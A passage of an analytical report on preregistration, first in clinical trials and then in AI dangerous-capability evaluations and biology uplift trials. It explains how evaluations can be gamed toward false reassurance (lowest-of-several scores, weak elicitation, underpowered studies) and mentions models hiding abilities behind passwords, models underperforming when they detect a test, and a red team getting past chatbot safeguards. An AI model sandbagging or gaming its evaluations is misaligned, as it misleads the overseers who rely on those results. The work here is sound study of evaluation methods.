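As in psychology, some departures are sensible, and those that researchers disclose do little harm. Most of the audits did not report how many changes had been disclosed, so the share of trials with a hidden switch must be somewhat lower than a third. But some auditors compared papers with the latest registry entry rather than the original. There is weak evidence that they found fewer discrepancies, which would be expected if researchers sometimes edit the entry to match the paper.

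*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which researchers reanalysed a trial's data using eight definitions of bleeding. A registry entry that said only "bleeding" would have fitted any of them. The treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition, a highly significant result, and by 6% under another, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

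The evidence on why researchers switch outcomes is mixed. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 switches that could be judged favoured a statistically significant result. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022) found switched primary outcomes in 23 of 101 trials, and none of the 23 papers mentioned the change. Only six of the 16 switches they could judge favoured a statistically significant result.

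Newer audits have found similar or slightly lower rates. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found discrepancies in 26.7% of 285 trials on digestive and liver disease. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found that the primary outcome differed in only 8 of 45 trials, although it compared publications with the final version of each registry entry. Secondary outcomes differed in 30 of the 45 trials, and exclusion criteria differed in 35.

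Prieto and colleagues describe a review of 600 trials in which the reviewers judged that 89% of the trials they could assess had no risk of this bias in the primary outcome. They could assess only 123, because they found no registry entry or protocol for the rest. This much more reassuring figure deserves some suspicion, because researchers who make their plans public are probably also more likely to follow them.

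### Registering after the trial has begun

Many researchers register trials retrospectively, after they start enrolling patients or even after they finish the analysis. The entry then looks like a plan, but the researchers may already have seen some of the results. Anyone who checks only whether a trial has a registration number will miss this.

Late registration is common. Pellat and colleagues found that 49% of the colorectal cancer trials they examined were registered late. Shang and colleagues found a better record in digestive disease, where 86% of trials were registered, about four in five of them prospectively. Even so, 14.5% of the trials in journals that required registration were unregistered. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* reports that 61% of 122 COVID-19 drug trials were registered before they started.

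Exercise trials have the worst record. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 361 trials of exercise for back pain, 23.3% of which were prospectively registered. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement and found that 13 were prospectively registered. Only four of those 13 reported a single primary outcome that matched a single primary outcome in the registry that had not been changed. This may be partly because no drug company sponsors these trials and no regulator is waiting for the results.

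### COMPare

A team at the University of Oxford tried to get each paper corrected while it was still new, whereas most auditors count discrepancies years later and publish a total. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked first for a protocol dated before the trial began and used the registry if they couldn't find one. They counted disclosed changes as correct reporting. When they found undisclosed changes, they wrote to the journal within its deadline for letters.

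They judged that 58 of the 67 trials needed a letter. On average, each paper contained 5.4 new outcomes that its authors had not declared as new. The journals published 23 of the letters:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
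| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction to one trial.

The figure of 58 in 67 overstates the problem in these papers, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter. Only 13 of the trials failed to report a registered primary outcome. The *New England Journal* rejected every letter, but it had reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly, the best record of the five journals. The editors of *Annals* objected that the changes made no difference to how readers should interpret the trials, and wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They may have been right about many of the trials, but readers can't judge that without knowing what changed, which the papers did not disclose.

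Other replies from editors were weaker. Two journals said they lacked the space to report every registered outcome, although the papers they published included outcomes that had not been registered. *JAMA* suggested that the people who run the registry should deal with its errors. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. Goldacre and colleagues had made that comparison, and it took them between one and seven hours per trial.

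### Giving reviewers the job

The obvious time to catch a switched outcome is before publication, when the editor can still refuse the paper. In one trial, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about the registration of the study under review. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies*, this had no detectable effect on discrepancies between registrations and publications. Reviewers could already look up a registry entry in a few minutes, so lack of information was probably not the main obstacle.

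*Discrepancy review* (2022) tested adding an extra journal reviewer whose only task was to compare the manuscript with its registration. It covered 21 manuscripts, 18 of them at a journal on nicotine and tobacco, and the authors dealt with most of the points the reviewers raised. This was a feasibility study with no comparison group, so it cannot show that the extra reviewer reduced discrepancies. Still, authors who want to be published can't ignore a reviewer the way they can ignore a letter sent after publication.

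### Trials that never report results

Some sponsors register a trial and then never post the results. In April 2026 the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, reported that results were missing for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the reporting law. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials. Sponsors who do report are often late. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit among 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024.

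The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write about the agency, think that happens in a limited number of cases (*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, 2026). In their experience, the usual causes of missing results are missed deadlines, staff who leave, and confusion over whose job it was. French figures give them some support. Registries had results within three years for 69% of the private-sector trials completed in France in 2021, but for only 21% of the public-sector ones (Prescrire, *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?*, 2026). If hiding bad news about products were the main cause, companies would probably do worse than public hospitals and universities.

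The FDA can fine a noncompliant sponsor up to $10,000 a day, or $14,724 after adjustment for inflation, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. Only 41% of the trials covered by a 2020 study had reported on time, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *Less than half of US clinical trials comply with reporting regulations*. The study estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, and one of its co-authors told Medical Xpress (2020) that the law had been "largely ignored".

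In practice the FDA sends letters rather than imposing fines. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, and Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found no fines in the previous five years. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that two more companies received letters in October. Nobody knows whether fines would work, because the agency has not tried them. Formal notices have been very few, but they seem to get companies' attention. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on noncompliance lists six notices from 2021 to 2024, and each has a response letter dated within about ten months.

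Outsiders have tried publicity instead. The *FDAAA TrialsTracker*, run by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, names each overdue trial and its sponsor and adds up the fines the government could have charged. After a year it listed over 1,000 overdue trials, and the Institute had heard from many sponsors who were using it to report on time. At universities audited by campaigners, the share of unreported trials fell from 30% in 2019 to 7% in 2021, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*.

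That is a large improvement for a project that took a website and some volunteers' time, though without a comparison group it is hard to say how much of it the audits caused. Universities care about their reputations, and posting a missing result is a simple, well-defined task. A tracker can also find missing results automatically, because the registry holds both the deadlines and the results. Switched outcomes are harder to detect because someone has to read the paper.

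### When outsiders cannot see the plan

Registration makes a switched outcome detectable, but someone still has to compare the plan with the paper, and that person needs enough authority to force a correction. Goldacre and colleagues did the comparison well but had no power to force corrections. The FDA has legal power over missing results but has rarely used it.

The Oxford team, like the critics of the Protzko paper, could at least begin without permission because the plans they needed were public. Audits of unpublished plans are much rarer. Of the 89 audits in the 2023 meta-analysis, 73 used public registries and covered about 6,100 studies. Seven used applications to ethics committees, which are not normally public, and covered 146 studies in total.

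Researchers can also use private plans to deflect criticism. In a companion paper on trial teams' replies, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) describe authors who replied that their outcomes matched a protocol that differed from their own registry entry. Outsiders could not read the protocol, so critics could not check the claim. Another trial, on high blood pressure, listed one set of outcomes in the registry in February 2015 and a different set in July, while its June protocol matched neither, so its authors could choose which plan to say they had followed.

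The Oxford team posted its coding of every trial online, which also protected the people under scrutiny because readers could check the team's work. They found two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had reported, and the team acknowledged both. The public can't catch a checker's mistakes this way if the checker works from confidential documents.

A developer that seals its plan for a dangerous-capability evaluation gives up this public scrutiny and has to rely on a paid checker. The checker should hold a single dated version, lodged before testing begins, so that nobody can produce a more convenient one later. It also needs the right to publish its findings without the developer's consent. Otherwise the developer could block criticism, as the two journals that rejected every letter did, and critics would be unable to compare the documents themselves.

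## The statistics of selection when a low score is the reassuring result

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a low score is the welcome result, so selective reporting produces false reassurance instead of false discoveries. A registered plan can stop a developer from reporting only the lowest of several scores. By itself, it doesn't fix a test with too few tasks or a plan that calls for weak elicitation, even if testers follow it faithfully.

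Researchers seem to favour null results when null results suit them. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) looked at experiments that assign subjects to groups at random. Researchers often check that the groups were alike to begin with, and they hope to find no difference. By chance alone, 5% of these checks should come out significant, but Chuard and colleagues found signs that fewer published checks do. Researchers may leave out the unwelcome checks or adjust the test until the difference is no longer significant, which the paper calls reverse p-hacking.

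### The choices open to a tester

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists about 30 researcher degrees of freedom in experiments on AI models. Many of them can lower the score on a dangerous-capability test, often without anyone intending it:

| Choice | How it can lower the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Testing an early version, or one trained to refuse |
| Prompt | Using a stock prompt that the model misreads |
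| Sampling settings (how randomly the model picks its words) | Keeping settings that suit conversation but not the task |
| Retries | Allowing one attempt where an attacker could make fifty |
| Tools | Leaving out software that an attacker would have |
| Compute budget | Cutting off long attempts before the model finishes |
| Grading | Giving no credit for partial answers that would still help an attacker |
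| Exclusions | Counting refusals and crashes as failures, or discarding surprisingly good runs |

With just three options for each of these eight choices, there are 6,561 ways to run the test. Someone testing a model can often try another by changing a line of text and waiting a few seconds, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit more people.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro ran one experiment in 2,430 ways to test for anchoring, the tendency of a number someone has just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. Vaccaro calls the experiment a simulation, although it used real models. The versions combined nine models, three sets of standing instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from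 clearly negative (the estimates moved away from the number) to above 1. A researcher could have picked defensible settings and reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

That spread overstates the freedom of someone testing one particular model for danger. This tester can't switch to another model, which leaves 270 of the 2,430 combinations, and some of the most extreme results in the full set are probably noise. On the other hand, the experiment did not vary the tools or the compute budget, and these can change a capability score a great deal. Vaccaro offers the experiment as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring itself.

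### Passing by luck and passing by selection

Suppose that a model can solve half of all tasks of some dangerous kind. An evaluator draws 20 of these tasks at random and registers a rule-out threshold of 8, so the model passes if it solves 8 or fewer. The model should solve about 10. The chance that it solves 8 or fewer is the sum of the chances of each score from 0 to 8:

P(8 or fewer) = [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,8)] × 0.5^20 ≈ 0.252

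C(20,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 20. A model that the test should flag is missed one time in four, even if nobody does anything wrong.

Now suppose that the developer runs the test five times, with 20 fresh tasks each time, and reports the lowest score. The model is caught only if it scores above 8 in all five runs:

P(lowest of five is 8 or fewer) = 1 − (1 − 0.252)^5 ≈ 0.77

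A longer test with the same pass mark of 40% does much better:

| Test | Passes in a single run | Passes if the developer reports the lowest of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, threshold 8 | 25% | 77% |
| 100 tasks, threshold 40 | 3% | 13% |

If the developer registers the number of runs and has to report them all, it can no longer pick the lowest score. A single run would still let the model through 25% of the time, because that rate comes from the size of the test. The five runs in this example contained 100 different tasks, and pooling them would have lowered the rate to 3%, compared with 77% when the developer chose the lowest score. So a plan should specify both the number of runs and how they will be combined.

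Lowering the threshold also makes a lucky pass less likely, but it fails more models that should pass. If the evaluator requires a score of 5 or fewer out of 20, the model in the example passes only 2% of the time, but a much weaker model that solves 30% of such tasks passes only 42% of the time. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 40, the weaker model passes about 99% of the time. An evaluator needs a good chance of clearing a model that should pass as well as of catching one that shouldn't, or developers will have reason to prefer a laxer test.

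These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks often aren't, because people write them in families that share a template. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 100 tasks carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Running the same 20 tasks five times mostly shows how consistent the model is on those 20, so it can't replace running 100 different tasks.

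### What a null result leaves open

A model can score zero on an evaluation even if it sometimes succeeds at the task. If its true success rate is *p*, it will fail 30 attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^30, which is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. An evaluator who sees no successes in 30 attempts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 9.5%. If the rate were 9.5%, an attacker who also made 30 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

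Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the same upper bound, so an evaluator needs about 300 clean attempts to bring the bound down to 1%. Kaur points out that developers could publish such bounds without extra work, since they already have the numbers, but they would have to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model report for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which listed harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out from the report how often a single response was harmful.

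Uplift studies have a similar problem when they report "no significant difference". Suppose 3 of 30 people complete a task without the model and 6 of 30 complete it with the model. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +28 percentage points, so the data do not rule out a model that nearly quadruples the success rate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a non-significant result as "consistent with both equivalence and insufficient power". A team that wants to find no significant uplift can therefore do so by keeping its study small.

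Medical statisticians deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. The evaluator first fixes a margin, the largest tolerable uplift. In a non-inferiority test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets out for comparing AI methods, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the difference must fall below that margin. An equivalence test is stricter and requires the whole interval to lie within the margin on both sides. Only the upper side matters for dangerous capabilities, because a model that makes attackers less effective does not add to the danger.

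Showing that uplift is below a set margin takes many more people. If 10% of the unaided group succeed and the margin is 10 points, two groups of 30 would fail the test even if they tied, because the upper limit of the confidence interval for the uplift would be 15 points. For an 80% chance of passing when the model gives no uplift, each group needs about 140 people. A margin of 5 points needs four times as many, which would be hard to arrange for laboratory work.

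An evaluator could also make the test easy to pass by choosing a generous margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, avoids this by publishing the tightest margin that the data support. An uplift study could do the same and report that the uplift is "at most 28 points", leaving readers to decide whether that is tolerable. A release decision still needs a threshold, and somebody should set it before the results are known.

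Rules borrowed from ordinary science can also be counterproductive in studies of danger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that trials state whether they test for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, which would help a great deal here. It also recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims that AI has an effect. That makes sense when the concern is hype about AI's benefits, but in a study of danger, fewer real uplifts would reach significance and "no significant uplift" would become easier to report. The stricter threshold should apply instead to the claim that any uplift is below the margin.

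### A faithful plan can still miss the ability

The worked example treated the 50% success rate as a property of the model alone, but it also depends on elicitation. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks with good tools and only 20% with a stock prompt. A tester who uses the stock prompt will see it pass the 20-task test 99% of the time. Using 100 tasks makes this false pass almost certain, because with the stock prompt the model could score high enough to be flagged only by chance, and a larger sample makes that less likely.

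Gaps of this kind are common. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more on certain agent tasks than differences between model versions. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, and gives this as a reason for standardising elicitation.

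The compute budget alone can decide the result. AISI has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested finished the attack until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An evaluator who had registered a limit of 10 million tokens and kept to it would have recorded a failure for every model, and an auditor would have had no grounds to object.

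### Elicitation rules that a plan can fix

A plan can require a minimum amount of effort from testers. METR (2024) drafted guidelines that require testers, at a minimum, to train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best available supporting software, and work through its failures on a practice set of tasks. The number of staff, hours and tokens could be public even if the methods stayed sealed. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

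Nobody knows how high the minimum testing effort should be. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there is always another way to improve a score, so there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. It suggests aiming for what a motivated bad actor would do, and says that going further is probably too cautious. Developers tend to be vague about how much effort they require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 75% on this criterion for tying its effort to attackers' resources and naming some techniques, but notes that the company could have specified those resources.

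The comparison with an attacker also works only for misuse. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their elicitation in that case, because testers can fine-tune a model without safeguards while the public gets only monitored access. If the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, there is no human attacker to compare testers with, so they would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do.

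Positive controls give better evidence that the effort was adequate. A positive control is a model already known to have the ability, on which the testers measure how often their procedure finds it. Kaur shows how the procedure's error rates affect the strength of a negative result. If the procedure finds the ability in 90% of capable models and gives a false alarm with 10% of incapable ones, a failure to find it is nine times as likely with an incapable model as with a capable one. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how the procedure performed on them.

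*The Elicitation Game* describes a way to make controls on demand. The researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability by other means. A method that fails on such a model is too weak to trust. Success is more promising, but hiding behind a password is artificial, and the ability may be harder to recover from a model that underperforms when it detects a test.

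Testers also need a rule for when to stop, and stopping when extra effort brings little gain can end testing too early. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance across seven models rose with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase brought roughly the same improvement, and AISI saw no plateau. On a curve like that, a rule to stop when another million tokens adds less than one point will always take effect eventually, while the model is still improving, whereas a rule to stop when a tenfold increase adds less than one point may never take effect. It seems better to register a budget that a serious attacker could afford, and to publish the whole curve so that readers can see whether it was still rising. METR's draft instead used a rule based on failures, under which testers fix every trivial fault and stop once they have dealt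 with all the major causes of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing.

Finally, a plan can let testers search for higher scores but not lower ones. METR's draft says that testers with several versions of a model should use the one that scores highest. They may exclude or repeat runs that went wrong, but if this lowers the score significantly, METR treats it as evidence of gaming. The draft treats a refusal as a trivial fault, which testers must fix or count as a success. Under that rule, the tasks that GPT-5.5 refused in SecureBio's tests could not have counted as failures.

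Taking the best score from several runs can also overstate a model's ability. The weaker model, which solves 30% of tasks, would exceed 8 out of 20 in at least one of five runs 45% of the time, so this would often raise a false alarm. Using separate tasks for tuning and scoring prevents this, provided that the testers score the model only once. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With a pool of 100 tasks, that leaves 20 to 30 for scoring, which is close to the 20-task test that a dangerous model passes one time in four. An evaluator who wants both strong elicitation and a reliable score needs more tasks.

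### Room for open-ended attack

Red-teamers object that a fixed plan gets in the way of their work. They find dangerous abilities by following up unexpected behaviour, and real attackers will not follow a registered protocol. Vaccaro takes the same worry seriously in research on AI behaviour, where unplanned exploration has led to important findings, but replies that registration still allows work labelled as exploratory and that researchers can confirm a surprising result in a new registered study.

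The reply is even stronger for dangerous capabilities. In psychology, an exploratory finding is weak evidence because it may be one lucky result among many. But a tester who gets a model to do a dangerous task has shown that the model can do it, however many attempts came first. Someone still has to reproduce and check the result, but nobody needs to have predicted it. An unplanned search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because readers can't tell how good the search was. Exploratory work should therefore be able to overturn a reassuring result from the registered test, but should never be the basis for one.

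Testers can also register a search without scripting it, by fixing only who takes part, for how long and with what access. Kaur warns against counting each prompt in such a search as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different person. Plans can also include branches, so a team might register that it will switch to a version without safeguards if the model refuses more than a tenth of the tasks. Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe registered plans as "not carved in stone" in *PREP-Eval*, their proposed protocol for AI evaluations, and expect evaluators to revise them and document what changed.

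The freedom to explore would let a developer try fifteen set-ups in private and register the one with the lowest score as its plan. Vaccaro would have researchers disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried. A dishonest developer could lie about this, but the International Network already advises evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they discarded any. If the developer had to file those logs with the third party that holds its sealed plan, the checker could see whether a discarded set-up had scored higher.

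## Trials of AI assistance in biology and their registered plans

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran a laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices do biology. The trial, which was the largest of its kind when it was published in February 2026, had two registered plans and found no significant difference on its main measure. Registration kept the researchers from presenting a more striking secondary result as the main one, but the trial still lacked the statistical power to detect a modest effect. OpenAI's report on an earlier study mentions no registered plan, and critics argued that a different analysis of the same data would have reversed the study's conclusion.

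### How the Active Site trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks did not connect to produce anything dangerous. One group of 76 could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

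The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The team registered this outcome before the participants started, and registered a fuller statistical plan after the trial had begun but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers from a public beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team had registered in advance which times' numbers would seed the draw, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient split. Two coordinators then collected the participants' samples and mixed them across groups before the assessors saw them, though the participants themselves knew whether they had AI.

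### The results

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. These comparisons overlap heavily because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

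Without a registered primary outcome, the team could have led with the 1.4-fold estimate or the 21 steps, or played both down if it preferred a reassuring result. Because the plan was on record, the paper reports the null result first and labels the pooled estimate as post hoc, meaning the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data.

Summaries of the results can easily omit that label. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for general readers, follows the primary result with a "best estimate" that uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times, without mentioning that this range comes from the post hoc model. The interval from the registered comparison was much wider, from 0.24 to 2.62. The paper's discussion also states that AI improved cell culture performance, but the planned comparison of success rates across all participants fell just short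 of significance. People with AI did succeed about six days sooner on average, and their advantage was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

### Why the trial had low power

The planners had expected far more people to succeed. They based their sample size on pilot simulations, which turned out to be badly wrong for two of the three core tasks:

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
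|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners expected AI to help most with cloning, but the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials.

The internet group had only five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate, for a significant result under the test the team used. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate would take about 350 people per group by the usual formula.

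Outside review of the plan would probably not have caught this, and a larger pilot would have been more useful. In a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it, closer than the planners' figures but still much too high.

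The trial is more informative about large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that uplift studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, such as a fivefold increase. The Active Site trial met that standard for a fivefold increase, which would have meant about 33% of the AI group succeeding. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That could reassure someone who would tolerate seven more successes per hundred novices, but not someone worried about a doubling. The plan doesn't settle which of them is right, because the team designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI, not to show that any benefit was below a set margin.

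### Changes to the plan

Hong and colleagues changed several success criteria during the trial and disclosed the changes. On the second day they added an easier pass mark for the warm-up task because so few people were reaching the remaining tasks. They also lowered the amount of DNA required in the cloning task before anyone had submitted a sample.

The most important change came after the trial had finished, when the team cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. The team said participants had received too little starting material to reach the original target, and it based the new one on what its own staff could achieve. Virus production was one of the three core tasks, so this also changed the primary outcome.

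The team did not yet know who was in which group, so it could not pick the threshold that favoured one side, although the change resembles the outcome switching that auditors find in clinical trials. Blinding is weaker protection against a threshold that makes the whole test insensitive, because a developer who wanted a null result could set it so high that almost nobody passed, without knowing anyone's group. Active Site lowered its threshold, which should have made a real effect easier to find. The paper gives its results under the new threshold. It would have been better to give them under the old one as well, as van den Akker and colleagues did when they changed their plan.

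The second registration replaced the z-test specified in the first with Fisher's exact test, for both the primary outcome and the individual tasks. A z-test is unreliable when very few people succeed, so the change was sensible for the primary outcome, which had nine successes. But 95 people succeeded at cell culture, enough for a z-test. For that task, Fisher's test gives a *P* value of 0.059, just above the 0.05 threshold. A plain z-test on the same counts gives about 0.042, which would have been significant, but a z-test with a common correction for small samples also gives 0.059.

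The team made the change before unblinding, and one result just under 0.05 among four secondary outcomes is weak evidence anyway, so this doesn't mean that they hid a finding. But the first plan named a test and still left open a choice that determined whether one result was significant. The paper links to both registered documents and the analysis code, so outsiders can find details like this.

### The board that cleared publication

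An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the trial's design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, each had a representative on the board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run. An ethics board and a biosafety committee also approved the work, but their job was to protect the participants and keep the laboratory safe.

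A board like this seems necessary, since researchers are poorly placed to judge the hazards of their own paper. But this one gave a developers' body a say in whether a study of developers' products could be published. There is no sign that the body misused that position. The result was fairly welcome to the industry, though, so we can learn little from the trial about how the board would have handled an alarming result.

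A cautious biosecurity expert might sincerely think an alarming result too dangerous to publish, so a board that can block the whole paper weakens any promise to publish whatever the trial finds. It would be safer to let the board remove hazardous details but not the main result, and to have funders' representatives step aside from that decision. The paper names the board's ten members but doesn't describe how they reached their decision or whether they asked for anything to be removed. Including this information would take little effort and would help readers judge how independent the process was.

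### OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also used GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Each participant did five written tasks, covering stages from choosing an agent to releasing it. Specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

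GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

That conclusion depended on a Bonferroni correction, which reduces false positives by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, among both experts and students. If it counted all 50 comparisons, each difference would have needed a *P* value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

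The psychologist Gary Marcus focused on the footnote. He argued that Bonferroni corrections suit a search through many unrelated measures, but that this study had one obvious question, whether people were more accurate with AI. He concluded that the correction had hidden a result that should have counted as significant. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with "a single preregistered test" and no correction.

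I't is a good objection, although some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker.

Marcus noted that experts with AI did better on all five tasks and compared this to five coins landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if one group happened to be more able, it would tend to do better on all of them. Marcus also highlighted one task on which four of 25 experts with AI reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. A gap at least that large in AI's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time, and this was one of many comparisons.

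Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the study too limited to settle much either way, because it tested access to information and not the ability to make anything. Walsh also described a dilemma over who should run such studies. Companies that fund their own studies will seem to have a conflict of interest, but independent groups may not get access to the unreleased or modified models the tests need.

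OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the alternative analysis and warning about missed dangers. Vaccaro and colleagues later gave a similar warning, and they recommend lenient corrections, with corrected and uncorrected results side by side. Still, a registered plan would have prevented most of the dispute if it had named total accuracy as the primary outcome or committed to the correction before anyone saw the scores.

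OpenAI could have registered such a plan without revealing anything hazardous. It withheld most of the tasks and the marking guide because they could help an attacker, but it could have published its choice of main outcome and statistical test, which contains no biology, and sealed the rest of the plan. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes run a secure registry for this purpose, with restricted access and independent review of the methods before data collection.

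OpenAI also kept its study small for secrecy, because every participant learned something about biological threats. The study could therefore detect only very large effects. Active Site used harmless tasks, so it didn't face that trade-off.

### Other uplift studies

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study at about the same time as OpenAI's. In the study, according to Walsh, small teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Partway through, RAND noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards and added a team with experience of language models. That team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. RAND attributed the higher score more to the team's members than to the chatbot. RAND did not name the chatbots, so nobody else could repeat the test on the same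 models.

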